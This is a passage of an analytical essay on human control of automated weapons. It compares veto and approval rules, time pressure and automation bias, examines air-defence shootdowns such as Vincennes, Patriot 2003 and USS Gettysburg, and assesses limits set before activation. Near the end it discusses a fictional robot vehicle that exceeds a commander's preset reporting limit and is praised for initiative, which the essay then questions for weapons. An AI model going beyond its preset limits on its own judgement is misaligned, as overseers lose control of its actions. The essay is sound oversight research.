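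Mitchell and colleagues tested a default of this kind as one of the four levels of automation in their drone simulation. Under "management by exception", the automation goes ahead unless the operator objects. This level performed best on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. Average performance alone is therefore a risky basis for choosing between the two rules, because it can hide an increase in the most serious mistakes.

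### Sharkey's case against a time-limited veto

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five levels of human control from strongest to weakest:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
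5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey regards the first level as ideal and the second as acceptable if the person has enough time and attention to deliberate. He rejects the other three. He objects to the limited-time veto partly because it rushes the decision. Deliberate reasoning is slow and easy to disrupt, so a person under pressure falls back on fast, automatic reasoning and tends to accept whatever the computer suggests. He also argues that because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, the veto undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.

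He gives examples of what automatic reasoning can get wrong. Someone who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles and build a story around them. A man firing a gun may look like a fighter to someone who has no time to notice that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. In both examples, the missing evidence is nearby, but a person has to look for it, and a short veto window discourages looking.

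The experiments on time pressure support part of this case, since haste made people less accurate and, in some settings, more likely to accept bad advice. But they don't show that people under pressure stop deliberating altogether. When the face-matching system was wrong, people who had looked for only two seconds still kept more than half of their original accuracy after seeing its answer.

Sharkey's fourth level also covers very different weapons. It includes both a gun whose supervisor has half a second to veto an attack and a loitering munition whose supervisor has a minute. His objection to attacking by default applies to both, but his objection to haste applies mainly to the gun, because only its supervisor has to rush. He does not discuss whether a ship under missile attack could wait for a person to deliberate, so his case is strongest for attacks on people and places where civilians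 may be present.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's levels with slight changes. They propose "if-then" rules that set how much human control the law should require for each weapon, based on its mission, its surroundings and how it carries out its tasks.

### Whether approval does better under time pressure

Requiring human approval removes the danger of hesitation, but people may still approve too quickly. AI targeting support is a useful test because the software only recommends targets and a person must approve each attack. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that lack of time can make this control meaningless too. They distinguish time pressure caused by the threat itself from pressure that commanders create.

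In a nuclear attack, the time pressure comes from the threat itself, because missiles usually arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. An AI system might detect the launch sooner, giving leaders more time. But even a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check the system's output, which could be slow if they could not see how it reached its conclusion. If the system saved four minutes and the check took five, leaders would have a minute less than before. If they skipped the check, they would keep the four minutes but rely on a warning that might be false.

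Amoroso and colleagues illustrate pressure created by commanders with reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, which the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. Anonymous sources told the magazines that AI had raised the number of targets the military generated from 50 a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the reports, the military knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

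If these accounts are accurate, approval failed there even though reviewers had much more time than the operator of a last-moment missile defence. Twenty seconds is too short to investigate whether a man belongs to an armed group, and checking the target's sex would not catch a mistake about that. The sources blamed the pace of work and the demand for more targets. With one recommendation in ten wrong, mistakes were too common for their rarity to be the main difficulty.

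Amoroso and colleagues add that blame can discourage people from rejecting an AI's recommendation, because they take the blame personally if they override it and are wrong, but can blame the AI if they accept a bad one. A supervisor with a veto has the same incentive, and can accept the system's decision by not acting.

Requiring approval still has an advantage, because an approver who refuses to hurry delays the attack instead of letting it proceed. But this protects people only if the approver is free to take longer. Amoroso and colleagues therefore recommend systems that slow down high-stakes decisions, along with clear responsibilities and training that makes operators more sceptical. A targeting office can slow down in this way, but a ship's crew has no time to do so when a missile is five seconds away.

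### Where speed and monitoring hardly affect each other

Time pressure does less harm when the right answer is obvious. In the face-matching experiment, when the system was wrong, people changed their answer to match it in 33 per cent of trials where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7 per cent where they had said they were definitely right. Some of those first answers were already wrong, so the share of correct answers that people gave up was higher than these figures. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports that deferring to a machine under time pressure also helps less when targets are easy to find, presumably because people can find them without help.

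Relying more on the weapon under pressure may do little harm when a sea-skimming missile approaches a warship in open water, far from civilian traffic. Few harmless objects fly so low and so fast, so the weapon has few chances to make a mistake and the crew can recognise the threat easily. But a wrong engagement would still happen too fast for the crew to stop it.

Speed and monitoring limits probably reinforce each other most when the supervisor has between a few seconds and about a minute to veto an engagement, because an alert supervisor could stop the weapon in that time but would have little to spare. If the window is a quarter of a second, no veto will work, so inattention makes no difference. If it is an hour, the supervisor may still be bored but does not need to hurry.

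A case can also feel clear when it isn't. When people in the face-matching experiment first said they were definitely right, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. A crew may feel just as sure that a track is hostile when the console has labelled it a missile and they have had no time to check anything else.

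## What air defence incidents show

Air defence crews have supervised automatic weapons longer than anyone else, and official inquiries have examined several of their mistakes in detail. If the argument from speed is right, some wrong engagements should have happened too fast for even an alert crew to stop, and if the argument from monitoring is right, crews should have let others through despite having time to stop them. Checking this requires knowing who fired, how long the crew had and what they could see in each incident.

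### A British Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They received no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

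The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide. An urgent response takes much less time than that, so the crew had time to hold fire. The inquiry also found that, had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

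The crew also had little evidence that the symbol was wrong. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

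Excessive trust in the machine explains part of the Tornado shootdown, and missing information, a separate problem from poor monitoring, explains much of the rest. Speed does not explain it, at least in the strict sense of making an effective veto impossible. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

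The crew may have been in the loop rather than on it. According to the British summary, they launched the missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If this was one of those incidents, a person approved the launch.

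### An American F/A-18, April 2003

The second shootdown, described in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), is a clearer test of supervision. John Hawley is a US Army engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years and studied the 2003 shootdowns for the Army.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which in effect replaced the veto with an approval rule. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director in charge of several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near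 where the missile should have been, and the seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The director had approved an engagement without realising it. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. His error resembles those in the experiments where people lost track of what automation was doing, but he lost track of the weapon's setting rather than the aircraft around it. He could not have learned from watching the radar more closely that his order would fire a missile.

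Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so a veto was still possible after launch. An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias and believes the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. He does not say how long the missile was in the air, so we cannot tell from his account whether an alert director could have stopped it.

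Accounts also differ on how far the soldiers were at fault. Hawley writes that crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not specify which procedures.

### Why Patriot crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three weaknesses behind the Patriot incidents. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its operators were trained to trust the software.

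The board thought this protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, a missile label can be untrustworthy even if the software rarely makes mistakes. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the objects displayed as missiles would be friendly aircraft.

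Hawley traces the trust to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where harmless traffic was not a concern. In 1991 crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because people could not handle every step of those engagements in time. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

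After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question involves both the difficulty of monitoring for long periods and the short time crews have to act.

Hawley doubts that training can solve the problem. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, but he is no longer sure what would count as adequate training for a supervisor. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He would still use a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people trying to control each engagement.

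The Army has since added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events don't follow the script.

### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain made the decision to fire. The incident is therefore evidence about human judgement under pressure rather than about a human's ability to veto an engagement started by a machine.

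*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the sequence using the Pentagon's investigation and later studies. The airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It appeared on the ship's radar at 10.47, and the captain decided to fire at 10.51. His crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings but got no reply, probably because the airline pilot was not listening to the channels they used.

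The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending, when the Aegis display showed that it was climbing. A change of track number may explain this error. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, so if he asked about the old number, anyone who looked it up would have found the Navy aircraft, which was descending. The officer responsible for air defence could have caught the mistake by checking the display, but did not.

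Another American ship, USS Sides, received the same radar data through a link. Its captain decided not to fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Specialists on Sides recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment Vincennes fired.

Four minutes was long enough to make the right decision, as the crew of the Sides did, so there was time for a person to stop the engagement. But haste probably contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon's investigation found that the captain had an "extremely short decision window" and that stress had probably affected the crew. Unlike in the Patriot shootdowns, the crew's mistake was to overlook correct data from the machine. The investigation also found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that judgement to people, although CSET writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

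The captain also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the ship's captain chose not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains more freedom to fire.

### Phalanx accidents in 1991 and 1996

Phalanx engagements give a supervisor far less time. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff (strips of material that confuse radar) to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit Missouri. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri aimed its Phalanx at a target that an American A-6 aircraft was towing. The gun shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected safely.

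The Jarrett case fits the argument from speed best. Once the gun had locked on to the chaff, a supervisor had at most seconds to object. The crew's best chance to prevent the firing was to take the gun out of automatic mode before Missouri fired its chaff. The Yūgiri case depends more on a human decision because, by the usual account, an officer ordered the gun to fire while the A-6 was still in range.

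### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation.

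Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night. The crew of Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed on the carrier, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly". Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF also had faults. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account that the identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The investigation nevertheless blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

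The captain ordered the shots, so this was another failure of human approval. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigation found his decision wrong given all the information available to him, though earlier decisions by him and others had constrained him. The people on watch didn't know that the IFF was faulty. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes.

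The events after the first launch are a better test of the power to stop. Within the same minute, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain did not order a stop for almost five minutes. The second launch came about a minute after the first, which left little time, but a prompt order might have prevented it. The War Zone reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

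Besides paying too little attention to the display, the crew trusted equipment they had reason to doubt, and the people who realised the mistake did not get the ship to stop the engagement. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships besides Gettysburg, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

### Approval failed more often than the veto

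Bode and Watts also examine two airliner shootdowns by other countries' weapons. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle apparently operated without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it, and it is uncertain how much its crew controlled the engagement.

In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Iran's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts think the weapon was probably in manual mode, because airliners fly so differently from cruise missiles that the software would not have confused them.

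| Incident | How the weapon came to fire | Time to decide | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain's decision | 4 minutes | Misreading correct data under pressure |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic mode | Seconds at most | Speed |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | After an order to fire | Unclear | Order given too early |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew launched | About 1 minute | Trust in the system and missing information |
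| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, after an order meant as preparation | Unclear | Confusion about the weapon's mode |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Probably the operator's decision | About 10 seconds | Time pressure and missing information |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain's decision | Unclear | Trust in faulty equipment and poor coordination |

Only the Jarrett and F/A-18 cases clearly involve a weapon firing in automatic mode. In most of the others, a person approved the shot, so a rule requiring approval would not have prevented it. These cases are better evidence of how people judge uncertain tracks under pressure than of how well a veto works.

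The lack of accidents caused purely by speed is only weak evidence against the argument from speed. Weapons that give a human only a few seconds to intervene mostly shoot at projectiles close to a ship or vehicle, where there are few bystanders to hit. A weapon that attacked people or vehicles equally fast would have many more chances to kill the wrong target.

The incidents give more support to the argument from monitoring, since the crews that fired in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases relied too heavily on their systems. But missing information mattered just as much in both.

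### Whether control has become "meaningless"

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems, and studied in detail how people worked with the four systems involved in the Vincennes, Patriot, Buk and Tor shootdowns. They argue that human control over some targeting decisions has become "meaningless" in two senses: operators cannot deliberate properly because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding, and human control has come to mean less as states have handed more tasks to machines.

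Bode and Watts argue that the use of air defence systems has created an unspoken international norm. At least 89 militaries use these systems, and diplomats often regard them as unproblematic, so a minimal human role can come to seem acceptable before states have agreed on what control should require. Bode and Watts also argue that blaming accidents on "human error" hides how these systems shape what an operator can see and do.

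The incidents support the first claim better for some engagements than for others. Several close-in systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue can reportedly go from detection to firing in about six seconds, which leaves very little time to deliberate. Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use a veto, but also cite the British finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The captain of the Sides exercised meaningful control by most definitions when he looked at the airliner's behaviour and held fire.

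The claim that control has declined over time is harder to establish. A catalogue of features can show that machines do more, but not whether operators catch mistakes less often than they used to. Detailed studies of shootdowns cannot show this either, because researchers selected cases in which control had failed.

Their proposed conditions for control are more persuasive. Operators should understand how the system chooses targets, where it fails, and what is happening around them, and they should be able to scrutinise the machine's choices and abort. Being able to abort was not enough in any of the three cases. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not understand what his order would do, and the Tornado and Gettysburg crews did not understand the situation.

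### How the Army and Navy use similar systems

Patriot and Aegis crews can choose from much the same modes. CSET compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis to see how an organisation's habits affect automation bias.

CSET found that the Army favoured automation while the Navy favoured human operators. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that its training relied on rote drills rather than judgement. In an Aegis engagement, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning.

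This comparison suggests that the same level of automation can leave people with very different amounts of influence. But it does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, and CSET doesn't claim that it does. Vincennes shot down an airliner under a system that favoured human decisions. The training manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is poor evidence of what the crew had learned. Under the same manual, sailors were to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right IFF response.

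Gettysburg fired a month after CSET published its report, and the incident makes the contrast less clear. The crew had a system built around human judgement, but they assumed their IFF was working, which the Navy's manual had warned against 33 years earlier. Operators can insist on making the final decision and still rely uncritically on the equipment that informs it.

The Army and Navy also faced different conditions. In 2003 Patriot had to find a few ballistic missiles among thousands of friendly flights, sometimes with poor communications. A fair comparison would need crews from both services to judge similar tracks with similar information.

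### Intercepts and vetoes that nobody investigates

Accidents give a one-sided picture of these weapons. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. CSET notes that the Army and Navy have used Patriot and Aegis successfully for decades. Houthi forces tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown.

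Successful intercepts show that the weapons can be valuable, but they don't show that the supervisor contributed anything. Official success rates can also be wrong. According to Bode and Watts, the United States claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall figure below 9 per cent.

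The best evidence that supervisors help would be the wrong engagements they had stopped, but these rarely become public because inquiries follow crashes, not cancelled engagements. The decision by the captain of Sides is well known mainly because another ship shot the airliner down.

The missing cases could greatly change the estimate of how often crews catch a system's mistakes. The public record shows two friendly aircraft lost to the Patriot system in 2003. Patriot might have proposed 20 engagements of friendly aircraft, of which crews stopped 18, and they would then have caught 90 per cent of its mistakes. The record is also consistent with the system proposing only the two engagements that ended in shootdowns, in which case crews caught none.

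Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives a rare count of decisions not to fire. It reports that American forces did not fire at six Iraqi missiles in 2003 because of where they were likely to land. It does not say whether people or software made those decisions, and none of the six was a case of someone stopping a mistaken engagement.

Supervisors can also look better than they are because some mistakes go unreported. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war. The public may never hear about a missile that misses a friendly aircraft, or a false track that disappears before anyone fires at it.

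The small number of engagements adds to the uncertainty. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent, were of friendly aircraft. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties, the two shootdowns amount to a risk of about one in 20,000 per flight. Neither rate measures how well supervisors used a veto.

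### Data that would settle more

If armed forces recorded every track that a weapon proposed to engage, including those it never fired at, analysts could calculate how many wrong engagements supervisors stopped, how many valid ones they blocked and how much time they had. Each record would need to show the weapon's mode, when the proposal appeared, when a person intervened and what the object turned out to be. Comparing cases in which supervisors had more or less time would help separate the effects of speed from those of inattention.

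Much of the evidence is secret or slow to appear. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions about Gettysburg. The findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). A confidential system for reporting near misses, like those in civil aviation, could capture cases that never lead to an inquiry, although people could not report mistakes they had not noticed.

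Exercises could supply cases that combat records lack. Testers could insert friendly aircraft that the weapon misclassifies, so they would know in advance which engagements a supervisor should stop. They could also replay recorded data from a real incident to many crews, deliberately repeating the comparison between Vincennes and Sides. To show with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors miss fewer than one mistake in ten, testers would need at least 29 independent trials with no misses. The trials would have to take place during long, ordinary watches, because crews who expect a planted mistake will look harder for one than crews at sea.

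## Control through limits set before activation

Even if trials showed that supervisors miss most of a fast weapon's mistakes, people might still control the weapon through what they decide before switching it on. This is the main reply to the arguments from speed and monitoring. It has three premises:

1. Controlling a weapon means determining what it attacks and with what effect, and people do not have to do this during the engagement.
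2. Before activation, people can fix what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often, and they can take their time over it.
3. If these prior limits are tight enough and the weapon keeps to them, it can carry out only engagements that a person has already judged acceptable.

If all three premises are true, a weapon can be under human control even though a veto would come too late to stop any of its engagements. The third premise is the most doubtful. It fails if the limits are loose, if the weapon can break them, or if the situation changes after the person has judged it.

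Armed forces already use weapons that make the final choice of target within constraints that designers or operators set in advance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists anti-radar systems, anti-tank systems, and long-range missiles that pick one ship out of a group.

### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Which objects can trigger an engagement | Harmless objects that look the same to the sensors |
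| Area | Where the weapon can engage | Who enters the area after activation |
| Duration | How long the commander's judgement has to stay valid | Changes within that time |
| Number of engagements | How much harm the weapon can do before a person looks again | Whether the permitted engagements are right |
| Operating mode | Which threats the weapon may engage without approval | Confusion about which mode is on |
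| Automatic halt | How long the weapon continues after a measurable fault | Faults that nobody thought to measure |
| Self-deactivation or self-destruction | How long a stray weapon stays dangerous | Everything it does before then |

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how people can limit a weapon before activating it. A weapon engages when its sensor readings match a target profile, which can combine heat, weight, speed and electromagnetic signals. A narrower profile matches fewer harmless objects. Planners can also enter a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as mapped schools and hospitals. They can limit the area where the weapon operates by fixing it in place, and keep bystanders out by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up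 barriers and warning signs on land.

Aegis crews choose operating modes through settings called "doctrines". Davidovic explains in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that a commander can combine several, so that the ship fires automatically at one kind of threat but waits for a person before firing at another. Modes can also cause mistakes. In 2003, for example, a Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire.

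An automatic halt can stop the weapon, send it back or destroy it when it leaves its area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), Cowen and Williams warn that a halt can come too suddenly, because "brittle" automation compensates for a growing problem until it abruptly fails. Their example is an unmanned boat that raises its engine power to hold position against a strong current or with seaweed around its propeller. They propose that the boat show its operator the growing deviation and reduce its automation before it fails. A gun built on this principle could switch from automatic to approval mode and warn the crew when its identification equipment first became unreliable.

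Limits on time and number of engagements are more dependable than limits on target type or area. A clock can enforce a ten-minute limit, and a counter can enforce a limit of four engagements, even if the weapon misidentifies its targets. A limit on target type relies on the same sensors and software that make those mistakes. For a mobile weapon, a limit on area depends on accurate positioning, and an enemy may jam or falsify satellite navigation.

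### A ship's gun with a ten-minute limit

Suppose a captain expects a missile attack from the north-west and switches the ship's gun to automatic. The gun may fire only at objects that approach the ship at more than 250 metres per second, within 1.5 kilometres, in a sector 60 degrees wide. This permission lasts ten minutes and covers at most four firings.

The sector is a sixth of the circle around the ship, and ten minutes is 1/144 of a day, so the gun has 1/864 of the opportunities to fire that it would have if it covered every direction for 24 hours. If one harmless object a day came close enough and fast enough to match the profile, and was equally likely to come from any direction at any hour, there would be about a 0.1 per cent chance of one arriving in that sector during those ten minutes.

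Crews switch the gun to automatic when fighting is near, which is also when friendly jets are likely to be returning. A friendly jet that flies fast towards the ship through the sector meets every condition for firing, so the gun will fire at it even when it is working correctly.

The gun could also fire at a false target or a slow one, as Jarrett's Phalanx did when it fired at chaff. Some of its rounds hit Missouri, because a limit on where targets may be doesn't limit where the rounds land. The crew can also enter the limits wrongly. If they measure the sector from the bow rather than from north, it moves whenever the ship turns.

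The limits can also leave the ship undefended, because the gun will not fire at a missile from the east, a missile arriving in the eleventh minute, a fifth missile, or a drone flying at 50 metres per second.

The limit of four engagements matters most if the other limits fail. In the earlier example of a weapon that started an engagement every 2 seconds, a supervisor with a stop time of 6 seconds halted it after four targets. A counter set to two would halt it after two targets, without anyone having to notice a mistake.

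### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a supervisor with a veto to watch this gun. They call autonomy within preset limits "boxed autonomy", and accept it on its own only if the area and time are so small that a person reliably chooses the target. If an operator fires several homing missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has chosen the targets. If the operator marks a "kill box" and a missile searches it for a target, as the British Brimstone can, they think the missile makes the choice. An early Brimstone that worked only this way did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

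They also reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. They argue that planning works for targets already known and mapped but helps little with targets that appear later. Under their "if-then" rules, a person should choose each target unless states agree on an exception.

| Weapon and use | What a person must do |
|---|---|
| Defence against objects only, in predictable surroundings | Supervise, with a veto |
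| Planned attack on targets that people chose beforehand | Confirm that nothing relevant has changed, then approve |
| Attack on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, such as a desert or the high seas | Approve each attack |
| Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm | In principle, choose the target |
| Anything that states have not exempted | Choose the target |

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also proposes different rules for different weapons. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and require strict limits and supervision for the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider their own default safer because, under it, a new kind of weapon that neither ban covered would still need a person to choose its targets.

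### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" to make decisions before activation more careful. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would first work through the weapon's decisions in a simulation that slows fast systems to a human pace, then record what the weapon may do when nobody can intervene. The directive would set out the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is for, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the weapon must keep.

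Setting limits before activation would give a commander time to deliberate, which a supervisor with half a second does not have. Devitt adds that the commander's signature is not enough, because a commander who has seen only selected facts about a weapon has not really authorised its actions, just as a patient's consent is invalid if doctors withhold information.

She admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Extensive evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed. She answers that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for, which favours narrow directives like the one for the ten-minute gun. But when a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, there is usually a relative or doctor to interpret it, and nobody can do that for a weapon that acts too fast for people.

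### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement drawn from "mission command", in which officers tell subordinates the purpose and limits of a mission and leave the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines in a similar way. They argue that direct human control cancels the speed that makes autonomous machines worth having and needs constant radio links, which an enemy can disrupt.

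Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues regard the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

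The detour seems reasonable when it may save a life, but giving a weapon the same freedom would undermine the case for setting limits in advance. If the ship's gun could fire past its ten-minute limit because its software calculated that this served the captain's purpose, the limit would no longer constrain the gun. Any approval would come after the extra firing, even later than a late veto.

Hepworth and colleagues also think this kind of command requires greater autonomy, since a robot that can do only a few things in narrow circumstances is of little use to a commander. But limits set before activation are most dependable for such simple machines, so Devitt's directive for a narrow task supports the reply better than a broad statement of intent does.

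### How much intervention is the minimum

McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that those responsible for an attack need enough information about it, and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change, to meet their legal duties. He treats this as risk management and, like Horowitz and Scharre, points out that armed forces already accept some weapons that nobody can guide after launch.

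Under this approach, the gun over open water might need little intervention, while a drone that searches a town for hours would need much more. McFarland acknowledges that the exact amount needed is difficult to specify. He also identifies the risk of "runaway failure", in which a weapon goes wrong and nobody can stop it. Limits on target type cannot contain this risk.

### Changes after activation

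The ICRC sets a demanding test for decisions made in advance. At activation, commanders must be able to judge every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period, and allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. Suppose that changes serious enough to upset this judgement happen at random, on average once every T hours. If the weapon stays active for t hours,

chance of at least one such change = 1 − e^(−t/T)

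If T is ten hours, the chance is 1.7 per cent for a weapon active for ten minutes, 9.5 per cent for one hour and 63 per cent for ten hours.

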